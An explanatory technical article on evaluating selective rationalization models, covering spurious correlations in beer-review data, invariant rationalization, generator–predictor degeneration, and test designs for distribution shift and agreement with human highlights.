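# Testing selected rationales: performance under distribution shift and agreement with human highlights

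## Rationales and the two tests put to them

Selective rationalization is a way of building text classifiers that show which words each prediction is based on. One part of the model, the generator, selects a small subset of the input words. A second part, the predictor, labels the text using only that subset. The subset is called the rationale, and a classifier built this way is called a select-then-predict model. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design, and researchers still work on it. For example, *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) applies it to film reviews and photographs.

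Rationales are attractive because they let someone who doubts a prediction inspect the words behind it. Those words may still be the wrong ones, so evaluators usually run two tests. They check whether the model still predicts well on data distributed differently from its training data, and they compare the selected words with those that people marked as decisive.

*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses as its example a beer review that shows why this is worth doing. The reviewer describes a gueuze, a sour Belgian beer, and scores its appearance, smell, palate and overall quality separately. The classifier must predict whether the smell score is positive, which it is. One sentence describes the smell as "lots of barnyaardy funk with tons of earthy aromas", with grass and lemon peel. Another describes the palate as "similar to the aroma", with sourness, citrus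 and oak. A third gives the verdict, "very funky and earthy gueuze", crisp and drinkable.

A classifier could guess the smell score from any of the three sentences, but only the smell sentence gives the reason for it. The palate sentence predicts the score because smell and taste are related senses, and beers that do well on one tend to do well on the other. The verdict predicts it because it sums up every aspect of the beer, including smell. Aspect scores are also correlated across the collection this review comes from, which holds about 1.5 million reviews from the website BeerAdvocate. Lei and colleagues report an average correlation of 63.5% between aspect scores, and 79.1% for the most closely linked pair.

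### How the model selects and predicts

The generator reads the whole review and gives each word a probability of selection. From these probabilities it draws a mask, a string of zeros and ones as long as the review. Words with a 1 go through to the predictor and words with a 0 drop out. Nobody supplies the correct mask during training. The data hold only reviews and scores, so the generator learns from the predictor's errors, together with two penalties that keep the selection readable:

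$$\Omega(m)=\lambda_1\sum_{t} m_t+\lambda_2\sum_{t}|m_t-m_{t-1}|$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the model selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the experimenter sets the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The $\lambda_1$ term counts selected words, and the $\lambda_2$ term counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so scattered selections get a larger penalty. For an eight-word text with both weights set to 1, the mask 00111000 selects three words in one run and has a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5. The mask 01010100 also selects three words, but none are adjacent, so its penalty is 3 + 6 = 9.

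Later versions control the length more directly. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes the distance between the selected share of the text and a preset level such as 10%. For the beer reviews, Chang and colleagues force the generator to choose a single chunk of 10, 20 or 30 words. The experimenters, not the model, therefore choose the rationale length, which matters when rationales are compared with anything else.

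The usual training aim is the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion:

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{S}} I(Y;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z=m\odot X$$

$X$ is the input text, $Y$ is the label, $m$ is the mask, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of masks that satisfy the length and contiguity limits. The sign $\odot$ means multiplication position by position, so the rationale $Z$ is the masked text. The mutual information between rationale and label, $I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y|Z)$, is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the rationale minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards.

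Suppose half of all smell scores are positive, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. A rationale that always leaves one label 90% likely lowers the remaining uncertainty, $H(Y|Z)$, to about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A word that appears equally often in good and bad reviews has a mutual information of 0. Since the data fix $H(Y)$, maximizing mutual information means minimizing $H(Y|Z)$. In practice, the predictor's loss stands in for $H(Y|Z)$, and the generator and predictor train together to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The formula has no term for the reason behind a label, so a palate sentence is as good a solution as the smell sentence if it predicts the smell score equally well.

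Joint training is also awkward because the generator needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, while the predictor needs sensible selections to learn the task. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid it by training the parts one after another. Their method, FRESH, first trains an ordinary classifier on full texts and scores how important each word is to that classifier. It then keeps either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring span and trains a new classifier on those snippets alone.

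### Post-hoc attribution, faithfulness and plausibility

The importance scores in FRESH are an example of post-hoc attribution, the more common way of explaining a classifier. An ordinary model processes the whole review, and each word is scored after the prediction. Some methods delete a word and measure how the output changes. Others use the gradient of the output with respect to the word's numerical representation, or fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the text, as LIME does. The top-scoring words form a rationale that looks like a selected one, but the full-text model received every word, so a low score is only an estimate that the word did not matter. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor never receives the unselected words, so it cannot have used their content. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls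 this "certification of exclusion".

That guarantee concerns faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Either can occur without the other. Suppose a full-text classifier predicts the correct smell score from the palate sentence, but an attribution method highlights "earthy aromas". That explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose a select-then-predict model passes only the words about sourness and oak to its predictor. That explanation is faithful because it shows what the predictor read, but it is implausible as a reason for a smell score. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an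 explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at a rationale, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Human opinions of a rationale, and comparisons with human labels, therefore measure plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, and score faithfulness from the model's behaviour. Sufficiency measures how closely the prediction on the rationale alone matches the prediction on the full text, and comprehensiveness measures how far the predicted probability falls when the rationale is removed. If a full-text classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the whole beer review, 0.90 on the smell sentence alone and 0.35 on the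 review without that sentence, the rationale is nearly sufficient (a loss of 0.05) and has a comprehensiveness of 0.60.

The distinction also appears in measurements. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compared three forms of post-hoc explanation. The form that pairs spans from different parts of the input did best on most properties, but there was a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

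### Faithful by construction, and still wrong

Jain and colleagues call their models faithful by construction because the classifier received only the snippet. This argument is hard to fault for the predictor, but it doesn't establish that the generator picked the smell sentence, and the generator could fail to do so in several ways.

The simplest is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data even though the feature is not what makes the label true. One example is the link between the palate sentence and the smell score, which is present in the dataset and which MMI training does not penalize.

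A model can also get stuck selecting the less predictive of two sentences. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* illustrates this with a payoff table for an input made up of a smell sentence and a less informative palate sentence. The payoff is −1 if the generator selects smell and the predictor has learned from smell, and −2 if both have settled on palate. Once both have settled on palate, switching only the generator to smell lowers the payoff to −10, because the predictor has never learned from smell sentences, and switching only the predictor lowers it to −20. Since neither change helps on its own, training can stop at the palate sentence.

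Liu and colleagues also show a beer review with a positive appearance score for which the model's entire rationale was a full stop. They call the example cherry-picked, but the mechanism is general. Because the generator sees the whole review, it can select full stops from positive reviews and something else from negative ones, and the predictor can learn to tell them apart. This correlation exists only in the selections, so it can arise even when the dataset itself is clean. To support this, they trained a generator on the length and contiguity penalties alone, so that it selected a roughly random tenth of each review. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same selections, so they contained little real sentiment.

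This experiment seems to be weaker evidence about the generator than about the predictor. The generator had no accuracy objective, so its training did not push it to encode the label in the words it selected. The predictor trained on scraps of text did poorly on validation data, which is consistent with memorization. The experiment does show that a predictor can reach high training accuracy on words that carry almost none of the meaning.

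*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports that a model of the original design, trained on appearance scores, tended to select colour words such as "yellow". The paper treats this as a sign of trouble because most descriptions of appearance start with the colour, whether or not the drinker liked the beer's appearance. But the colour words are in the appearance sentence, so a comparison with sentences that people marked would count them as correct.

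The hardest cases concern information that the generator adds through its selection. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the mask alone can reveal the label, for instance through the positions of the selected words. They trained a classifier to predict the decisions of existing select-then-predict models from the masks, without the words. On film reviews it scored 69% for the design of Lei and colleagues and 54% for FRESH, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that the predictors could have used this signal, but that the result does not prove they did.

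They also describe a possible case in which the selector bases its decision on one span and passes another to the predictor. In the beer review, the selector could base its decision on the palate sentence and then pass on only "earthy aromas". The predictor would have received text only from the smell sentence, and people would find the rationale entirely convincing, but the palate sentence would still have determined the outcome. The certification that unselected text was excluded therefore applies to the predictor alone, not to the selector and predictor together.

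### What each test asks

The shift test measures whether the model still predicts well once the suspected correlation changes. It relies on environments, which are parts of the data that differ in how their features are distributed. In Chang and colleagues' setting, the link between the true reason and the label stays the same across environments, while the links between other features and the label change. They suggest the brand of beer as a possible environment, since some brands are better in appearance and others in palate. An in-distribution test set has the same mix of features as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test set has a different mix, such as many beers that smell good and taste bad.

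Suppose smell and palate scores agree in 90% of the training reviews and in 50% of the OOD reviews. A model that reads only the palate sentence, and reads it perfectly, will score 90% on the in-distribution test set and 50% on the OOD set. One that reads the smell sentence perfectly will score 100% on both. Stable accuracy is meant as evidence that the selected words predict the label through a relationship that still holds outside the training data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, run such tests without retraining. They use a full-text model as the reference point, which is needed because any classifier normally loses some accuracy on unfamiliar data. They assume that a select-then-predict model's rationales generalize better the closer its accuracy comes to that of the full-text model.

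The overlap test measures how well the rationale matches the human highlight, the words or sentences that an annotator marked as the reason for the label. In the beer data, annotators tagged each sentence of 994 reviews with the aspects it covers, so the highlight for our label is the smell sentence. Evaluators report precision (how much of the rationale lies inside the highlight), recall (how much of the highlight the rationale captures) and F1, which combines the two.

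Researchers differ somewhat on what overlap with human highlights shows. DeYoung and colleagues treat it as a measure of plausibility, which does not establish that a model relied on the words. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, express the same reservation about F1, though they note that the field customarily judges these models by task performance and overlap. Liu and colleagues make overlap their main measure of rationale quality, arguing that a predictor can be accurate on trivial patterns. The two positions are fairly close, because the design of a select-then-predict model already determines which words the predictor reads. Human highlights can then serve as a reference for whether those were the right words, provided that people know the reason for the label, as they plausibly do for the smell of a beer.

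### The order of work

The evaluator first chooses a distribution shift, which determines which wrong rationales the test can catch. Reviews in which smell and palate disagree will expose a model that relies on the palate sentence, but may not expose one that relies on some other cue. The evaluator then runs the trained model, unchanged and at a stated rationale length, on the in-distribution and OOD test sets, alongside a full-text model. Next, the evaluator gets human highlights, either from an existing set such as the 994 beer reviews or from new annotators, who should not see the model's selections, and scores their overlap with the model's rationales for the same reviews. Finally, the evaluator considers accuracy under shift and overlap together, because a model can stay accurate using words that no annotator marked, and can match the annotators by selecting colour words that have little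 to do with whether the drinker liked the beer.

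## Why accuracy on familiar data cannot show that the right words were chosen

Accuracy on an in-distribution test set is the easiest thing to measure for a select-then-predict model, but it is weak evidence about which sentence the model selected. Chang and colleagues show this with a small probabilistic model of the beer review.

The model has four yes-or-no variables. $Y$ is the smell score, where 1 means positive. $X_1$ is the smell sentence, $X_2$ the overall verdict and $X_3$ the palate sentence, where 1 means favourable. The smell sentence influences the score, and the score influences the verdict. The palate sentence depends on the smell sentence and the verdict but has no direct connection to the score.

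### Three sentences that predict equally well

Half of the smell sentences are favourable, and the score agrees with the smell sentence 90% of the time. The verdict agrees with the score equally often:

$$P(X_1=1)=0.5$$
$$P(Y=1|X_1=1)=P(Y=0|X_1=0)=0.9$$
$$P(X_2=1|Y=1)=P(X_2=0|Y=0)=0.9$$

The palate sentence matches the other two when they agree, and is a coin toss when they don't.

These figures run from the score to the verdict, while a predictor has to go from the verdict to the score. Positive and negative scores are equally common here, so Bayes' rule gives

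$$P(Y=1|X_2=1)=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.9$$

Among reviews with a positive score, smell and verdict are both favourable in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the palate sentence is then favourable too. Smell and verdict disagree in another 18%, and the palate sentence is favourable in half of those. The palate sentence is therefore favourable in 81% + 9% = 90% of positive reviews, again matching the 0.9 rate, and by symmetry $P(Y=1|X_3=1)$ is also 0.9.

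A predictor can therefore be right 90% of the time by reading any one of the three sentences. Each sentence has the same mutual information with the label, 0.53 bits, so the MMI criterion scores them equally if the length limit allows only one.

A looser limit makes things worse because the criterion then favours adding the verdict to a rationale that was already correct. The smell and verdict sentences together have 0.74 bits of mutual information with the label, since the label is about 99% certain when they agree. Accuracy stays at 90% because the two sentences cancel out when they disagree.

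### Moving to a second environment

Now suppose that 60% of smell sentences are favourable instead of 50%, perhaps because the reviews cover a better brand, and nothing else changes. Of 1,000 reviews, 600 have a favourable smell sentence, and 540 of those have a positive score. The other 400 have an unfavourable smell sentence, and 40 of those have a positive score. In total, 580 reviews are positive and 420 are negative.

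The verdict is favourable in 90% of the positive reviews (522) and 10% of the negative ones (42), so

$$P(Y=1|X_2=1)=\frac{522}{522+42}\approx0.926$$
$$P(Y=0|X_2=0)=\frac{378}{378+58}\approx0.867$$

Among the positive reviews, smell and verdict are both favourable in 486 and disagree in 90, which gives 486 + 45 = 531 favourable palate sentences. The same count for the negative reviews is 6 + 45 = 51. Hence

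$$P(Y=1|X_3=1)=\frac{531}{531+51}\approx0.912$$
$$P(Y=0|X_3=0)=\frac{369}{369+49}\approx0.883$$

Both probabilities for the smell sentence are still 0.9. Chang and colleagues conclude that even this small change exposes the other two sentences.

But it exposes them only if someone compares these conditional probabilities. The verdict still gives the right answer in 522 + 378 = 900 of 1,000 reviews, and the palate sentence in 531 + 369 = 900. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would see 90% for all three.

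Accuracy differs between the sentences when the link between the verdict and the smell score changes. Suppose the evaluator collects beers that smell good but disappoint overall, and beers that smell bad but please overall, so that the verdict agrees with the smell score in only 10% of reviews. The accuracy of a predictor that follows the verdict then drops from 90% to 10%. The palate sentence agrees with the smell score as often as the other two sentences do on average, so its accuracy drops to 50%.

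| Test data | Follows smell | Follows verdict | Follows palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% favourable smell sentences | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Link between verdict and score inverted | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A predictor that learned to weigh smell and verdict equally also drops to 50%, even though half of its rationale is correct.

### The invariance condition

Chang and colleagues' remedy is to add a constraint to the MMI criterion:

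$$Y\perp E\mid Z$$

$Z$ is the rationale, $E$ is the environment and $\perp$ means statistical independence. Once the rationale is known, the environment must give no further information about the label. The smell sentence meets this condition, because the chance of a positive score when it is favourable is 90% in both environments. The verdict fails it, because the chance of a positive score after a favourable verdict is 90% in one environment and 92.6% in the other. The idea comes from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which presents a method for finding features on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment.

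Three networks trained together approximate the constraint. The generator selects the rationale. One predictor sees only the rationale and has loss $\mathcal{L}_i$. A second predictor sees the rationale and the environment label, and has loss $\mathcal{L}_e$. Each predictor minimizes its own loss, while the generator minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_i+\lambda\,h(\mathcal{L}_i-\mathcal{L}_e)$$

where $h$ is an increasing function such as $\max(0,t)$ and the experimenter sets the weight $\lambda$. If both predictors are flexible enough and fully trained, the losses equal $H(Y|Z)$ and $H(Y|Z,E)$, so their difference measures how much the environment adds to the rationale. A generator that selects the verdict gives the second predictor an advantage and pays a penalty for it. Only training needs the environment labels.

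This signal can be faint, as it is in the toy example. If half the training reviews come from each environment, knowing the environment removes only about 0.0017 bits of the uncertainty about the label that remains once the verdict is known. The verdict also predicts the pooled labels better than the smell sentence does, by nearly the same amount, so the objective favours the smell sentence only if $\lambda$ is above about 1. Real data also has sampling noise, and the difference between 0.900 and 0.926 reaches twice its standard error only with roughly 1,900 reviews from each environment. Useful training environments probably have to differ by much more than these two do.

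Balancing the labels can even reverse the result. Suppose an experimenter resamples the second environment until half its scores are positive. The verdict's conditional probabilities return to 0.9, while those of the smell sentence become 0.867 and 0.926, so the constraint would now accept the verdict and reject the smell sentence. Chang and colleagues balance the labels in their beer environments, but those environments differ in how strongly the aspect scores are correlated, and that difference should still expose the wrong sentences.

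Theoretical work on invariant risk minimization gives more reasons for caution. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which some features keep a fixed relationship with the label and others vary by environment. In the linear case, the method recovers only the stable features if there are more training environments than varying features. With fewer environments, it relies on varying features. In the non-linear case, the paper constructs a predictor that looks almost ideal in training but has nearly zero accuracy once the varying correlations reverse. The original paper's results are more encouraging. Its experiments often needed only two environments, although it offers no guarantee for the non-linear case. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) finds that the practical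 version can miss the right invariance even on very simple problems and is extremely sensitive to sampling.

These results mean that a model trained for invariance still needs to be tested under distribution shift. They don't refute the three-network method, because none of them is about selecting words.

### The worst-case theorem

Chang and colleagues also prove that the smell sentence is the safest choice if the test environment is as bad as possible. An imagined adversary sets three things after training: how often the smell sentence is favourable ($\pi_1$), how the verdict depends on smell and score ($\pi_2$), and how the palate sentence depends on the other two ($\pi_3$). The adversary cannot change $P(Y|X_1)$. The theorem states that $Z=X_1$ solves

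$$\min_{Z}\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3}\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(Z;\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3)$$

where $Z$ may be any combination of the three sentences.

Whatever the rationale contains, the adversary can make the verdict and the palate sentence unrelated to the score. Only the smell sentence is then informative, so no rationale can have a lower loss than the smell sentence alone. The loss of the smell sentence doesn't depend on what the adversary does to the other two. In the toy example, that loss is 0.47 bits per review. A predictor that learned to give 90% probability to the label the verdict indicates has a loss of 1.74 bits when the verdict becomes uninformative, and 3.0 bits when the link between verdict and score is inverted. Giving each label a probability of 50% would result in a loss of 1 bit.

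The theorem assumes that the causal diagram is right, that there is enough training data, that the predictor doesn't receive the environment as input, that it is flexible enough, and that training reaches the global optimum. These are strong assumptions for a neural network. The theorem identifies the best sentence but doesn't show that the three networks will find it. It also concerns the worst possible environment, whereas an evaluator usually has one or two test sets, which may be much less severe.

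### Shifts that give the wrong answer

The simplest way for the test to fail is for the new reviews to keep the old correlation. If the verdict still agrees with the score in 90% of reviews, the right and wrong rationales both score 90%, even if the beers are unfamiliar. If the correlation is stronger in the new data, say 97%, the model that uses the verdict scores seven points higher than the one that uses the right words.

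This seems to be common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) found that on most widely used benchmarks for distribution shift, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They argue that a shift that penalized reliance on spurious correlations would not produce this strong positive relationship, so most of these benchmarks are unsuitable for measuring that reliance.

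An average can also hide a shift. If the link between verdict and score is inverted in only a tenth of the test reviews, a predictor that follows the verdict still scores 82%, which could be mistaken for an ordinary loss on unfamiliar data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard OOD test sets for such groups and found coherent subsets, sometimes more than half of the test set, in which higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. It is therefore worth reporting accuracy separately for reviews where the suspected cue agrees with the label and reviews where it doesn't.

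The link between cause and label may also change. Suppose the test reviewers score smell erratically, so their scores match their own smell sentences only 70% of the time. The accuracy of a predictor that uses the smell sentence drops to 70%. The verdict still reflects whatever score the reviewer gave, so a predictor that uses the verdict stays at 90%, and one that uses the palate sentence scores 80%. The shift test would rank the smell sentence last, even though it is the correct rationale. An evaluator could not detect this from the accuracy figures, and so needs an outside reason to believe that people in both datasets label in the same way.

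### Correlations that the generator creates

The misleading correlations discussed so far were in the data. For the full stop that served as a rationale for a positive appearance score, the correlation came from the generator's selections instead. Liu and colleagues call a pattern $T$ trivial if it is independent of the label in the original data, so that $P(Y|T)=P(Y)$. But the predictor receives only what a particular generator $g$ selected, so it learns $P(Y|Z,g)$ instead of $P(Y|Z)$. A trivial pattern can therefore be strongly related to the label in the text the predictor learns from.

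Suppose there are 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, all containing both full stops and commas. The generator selects a full stop in 400 of the positive reviews and 50 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. A review whose rationale is a full stop is then positive with probability 400/450, or 89%. The predictor can predict "positive" for a full stop and "negative" for a comma, and be right on 850 of the 1,000 reviews. The selected mark has about 0.40 bits of mutual information with the label, although the presence of either mark in a review has none.

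Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *FR*, describe how the imbalance can start. An untrained generator selects more or less arbitrary words, the predictor overfits to whatever distinguishes them, and the generator then learns to select more words like them. In their tests, the rationales usually improved when the predictor learned more slowly than the generator, and were best when its learning rate was about a fifth of the generator's.

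Liu and colleagues' random-selection experiment isolates the predictor's role in this. Their predictor reached 95% training accuracy on randomly selected fragments, while a full-text predictor reached only 58% on the same fragments. The experiment used aroma reviews from a version of the beer data in which earlier researchers had removed most of the correlation between aspects. The reviews average 144 words, and each fragment was only about 14 words long.

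That 58% may slightly underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because the full-text predictor had never been trained on fragments. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier trained on a random 10% of the words in appearance reviews reached 65.7% on held-out reviews, compared with 87.6% for full text. Both 58% and 65.7% are still far below 95%.

### Why a validation set may not catch it

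Ordinary validation is enough to detect random selection. The predictor trained on random fragments did badly on validation reviews because the fragments of a new review have no systematic relation to its label.

A trained generator is different because it also reads the new reviews. If it can recognize a positive review from the full text, it can select a full stop there too, and the predictor will again give the right answer. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this kind of collusion "degeneration". In its simplest example, the generator selects the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. This one-word rationale predicts the label perfectly, on new texts as well as old ones, but does not explain it. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) gives a version in which the generator selects a comma for negative texts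 and a full stop for positive ones.

The *FR* paper tested this by deliberately inducing poor word selection. Before joint training on palate reviews, Liu and colleagues taught the generator to select or omit a review's first word according to the label. They then trained the generator and predictor together as usual. Without this pretraining, the original design of Lei and colleagues reached 90.0% test accuracy and an F1 overlap with human highlights of 65.5. When the generator began with a first-word code that was 75.5% accurate, test accuracy was 87.6%, but F1 fell to 8.8. With a weaker code, 63.1% accurate, test accuracy was 87.2% and F1 was 43.9. Test accuracy therefore varied by less than three points across models whose rationales differed greatly in quality.

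This starting point was artificial, so the result shows that collusion can survive training but not how often it arises. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* has a more natural case, in which the generator also received the label that a full-text classifier had predicted. On appearance reviews, with 10% of words selected, held-out accuracy rose from 82.1% to 87.1% with this extra input, but the share of selected words inside the human highlights fell from 86.1% to 68.4%. Anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy would have picked the one with worse rationales.

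The same paper proposes detecting the problem without human highlights by training another predictor on the words that the generator left out. If the rationale contains the reasons for the label, the remaining words should predict it poorly. In a dataset of only appearance sentences, the label-aware generator's rationales gave 87.0% accuracy, but the words it left out gave 85.8%, more than the 83.1% from the words left out by random selection. Training the generator to make the leftover words uninformative changed its two figures to 85.3% and 73.6%. In data with real spurious correlations, the check can count against a good rationale. For example, a good rationale for smell leaves out the verdict and the palate sentence, which predict the score quite well.

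The 2025 paper instead uses an attack, in which Liu and colleagues train a second generator, the attacker, to select words from a review that make the existing predictor give the wrong label. This is easy if the predictor treats a full stop as positive, because negative reviews contain full stops too. But if the predictor responds only to real praise, a thoroughly negative review contains few words the attacker can use. The attack succeeded very often against the original design, but its success rate dropped to around 50% after they trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative.

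Larger models have not eliminated degeneration. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) points out that MMI training does not prevent it when the generator and predictor share biases from pre-training or are powerful enough to develop a common code. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) still treats degeneration as an open problem and proposes a framework for pre-trained models.

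A shift in the data may not expose degeneration either. Suppose the generator bases its decision on the smell sentence, as it should, but passes on the result by selecting either a full stop or a comma. Inverting the link between verdict and score then has no effect, and the model keeps its 90% accuracy on the OOD test set with a punctuation mark as its rationale. A comparison with human highlights would reveal the fault.

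## Building a test set that differs from the training data

An evaluator who suspects a particular cue, such as the palate sentence, can change its link to the label and leave everything else alone. This shows clearly whether the model relies on that cue. An evaluator with no particular cue in mind can test the model on texts from another source or period, or on newly written ones. This can catch cues that nobody thought of, but a drop in accuracy is harder to explain.

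| Design | What changes | What a poor score suggests | Main cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected tokens | Link between an added token and the label | The model relies on the token | A short script and retraining | Models treat the token like a natural cue |
| Resampled data | How often a natural cue agrees with the label | The model relies on that cue | Labels for the cue; many discarded texts | Little else changes |
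| Another dataset | Topics, writers, vocabulary | Something the model relies on no longer holds | Little, if the dataset exists | Labels mean the same thing in both |
| Contrast sets | The few words that decide the label | The model doesn't respond to those words | Minutes of expert time per text | The edit changes nothing else of importance |
| Functional tests | The whole text, written from a template | The model lacks a specific skill | Writing templates | Short artificial sentences resemble the task |
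| Distracting sentences | Irrelevant text added to the input | The added text influences the model | A script or a list of sentences | The label stays the same |
| Later periods | Whatever changed over time | Something the model relies on is out of date | Dated texts | Something relevant did change |

### The punctuation experiment

Chang and colleagues used injected tokens on the IMDb collection, which has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, each labelled positive or negative. They put one punctuation mark $S$, either a comma or a full stop, at the start of every review:

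$$P(S=\text{comma}\mid Y=1,e_i)=P(S=\text{full stop}\mid Y=0,e_i)=\alpha_i$$

Here $Y=1$ means a positive review, $e_i$ is the environment, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of the link. They split the training reviews at random into two environments, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.7. They divided the original test reviews into a validation set with a strength of 0.5 and a test set with strengths of 0.1 and 0.3. A comma therefore begins about 90% of positive reviews in the first training environment, but only about 10% where the strength is 0.1. The reviews are otherwise unchanged, so words of praise and complaint are as informative as before.

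Anyone repeating the experiment should use the formula in the published paper. The preprint by Chang and colleagues gives the same comma probability for both labels, which would make the mark useless as a cue. This looks like a misprint, since their results depend on the mark being informative. The preprint also puts a mark at the start of each sentence, while the published version uses one per review. Chang and colleagues have released their code, so readers can check these details there.

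A rule that predicts "positive" after a comma and "negative" after a full stop is right for 90% of reviews in one training environment and 70% in the other, or 80% overall. It is right for 50% of reviews in validation and, if the two test strengths cover equal numbers of reviews, 20% in the test. The invariance penalty also has a much stronger signal here than in the toy beer example. Once the punctuation mark is known, knowing the environment removes another 0.047 bits of uncertainty about the label, compared with 0.0017 bits once the verdict on the beer is known in the toy example.

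| Model | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Test reviews with the mark in the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMI model | 78.90% | 72.25% | 78.24% |
| Invariant model | 86.65% | 87.05% | 0% |
| Full-text model | 82.90% | 78.00% | 100% |

The MMI model, Lei and colleagues' original design, selected the mark in more than three quarters of the test reviews. The three-network method never selected it and was almost 15 points more accurate.

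The predictor did not rely on the mark alone, however. If it had followed the mark whenever the generator selected it, it would have been right in about 20% of those reviews. Even with perfect predictions on all the others, its accuracy would have been about 37%. It scored 72.25%, so the rationales must also have contained useful words about the film. An evaluator therefore needs both the selection rate, which shows how often the generator chose the wrong token, and the accuracy, which shows how much this harmed the predictions.

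The full-text model is also an unreliable baseline because its input included the mark. Its score fell by almost five points between validation and test, and the invariant model beat it by nine points. A second full-text model, trained and tested on the same reviews without the marks, would better estimate how well a model can do using the reviews alone.

Both accuracy columns are out-of-distribution, since even the validation strength of 0.5 differs from training. To measure the full drop in accuracy, an evaluator should hold out some reviews and add marks to them at strengths of 0.9 and 0.7.

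The main advantage of this design is that it needs no human highlights, because the evaluator already knows that a comma at the start of a review is not a valid reason for its label. But the token has to be in the training data, so the design requires retraining and tests a training method instead of a finished model. The way a method is trained can also guarantee that it fails the test. Chang and colleagues left out the three-player method from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which trains the generator to leave nothing predictive behind and would therefore have to select every mark.

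The test is also fairly easy for an invariance method, because the cue is a single token in a fixed position and the environments differ in exactly the correlation the method should reject. Although failure is a bad sign, success is only weak evidence that the method could reject a palate sentence, which shares much of its vocabulary with the smell sentence.

### Resampling, other datasets and later periods

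Resampling weakens a naturally occurring correlation. Chang and colleagues do this in their second experiment, on beer reviews, by selecting reviews in which the scores for different aspects are hard to predict from each other. The texts are real, and a model might plausibly learn the cue.

Selecting reviews to reduce the agreement between scores shrinks the test set. If smell and palate scores agree in 90% of 10,000 reviews, only 1,000 reviews have scores that disagree. A test set with 50% agreement can then have at most 2,000 reviews, and one with 10% agreement at most 1,111. The evaluator also needs a label for the cue, which the beer data provide as a palate score. The selected reviews may also be unusual in other ways. Beers with high smell scores and low palate scores could belong to particular styles, so some of the drop in accuracy might come from unfamiliar vocabulary.

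Using another dataset for the same task avoids this work. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) include this method in *ER-TEST*, a protocol for evaluating models trained by explanation regularization, which trains a model to rely more on the words that people marked. They train and tune the model on one dataset, then run it unchanged on the test sets of others. This resembles real use, but the evaluator doesn't control what changes. The old correlation may still hold in the new data, and if accuracy falls, the cause could be new topics, new writers or a different labelling rule.

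Test data from a later period raises the same difficulty, but at least it comes from the same source as the training data. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) divides six datasets by date. For Amazon reviews of digital music, the training set has 101,774 reviews from August 1998 to May 2016. One test set of 16,963 reviews comes from the same years, and two later ones of 16,962 reviews each cover May to December 2016 and December 2016 to September 2018. The same-period test set is essential for separating the effect of time from the ordinary difference between training and test accuracy.

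In news classification, HardKUMA, a later variant of Lei and colleagues' design, fell from 85% on the original test set to 77% on the latest one, while SPECTRA, another select-then-predict model, did better on later reviews of pantry products. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the two models are reliable on later data only if they already match a full-text model on data from the training period. The length of the gap also matters, and their last set of news articles covers just 50 days, starting about a year after the training articles end.

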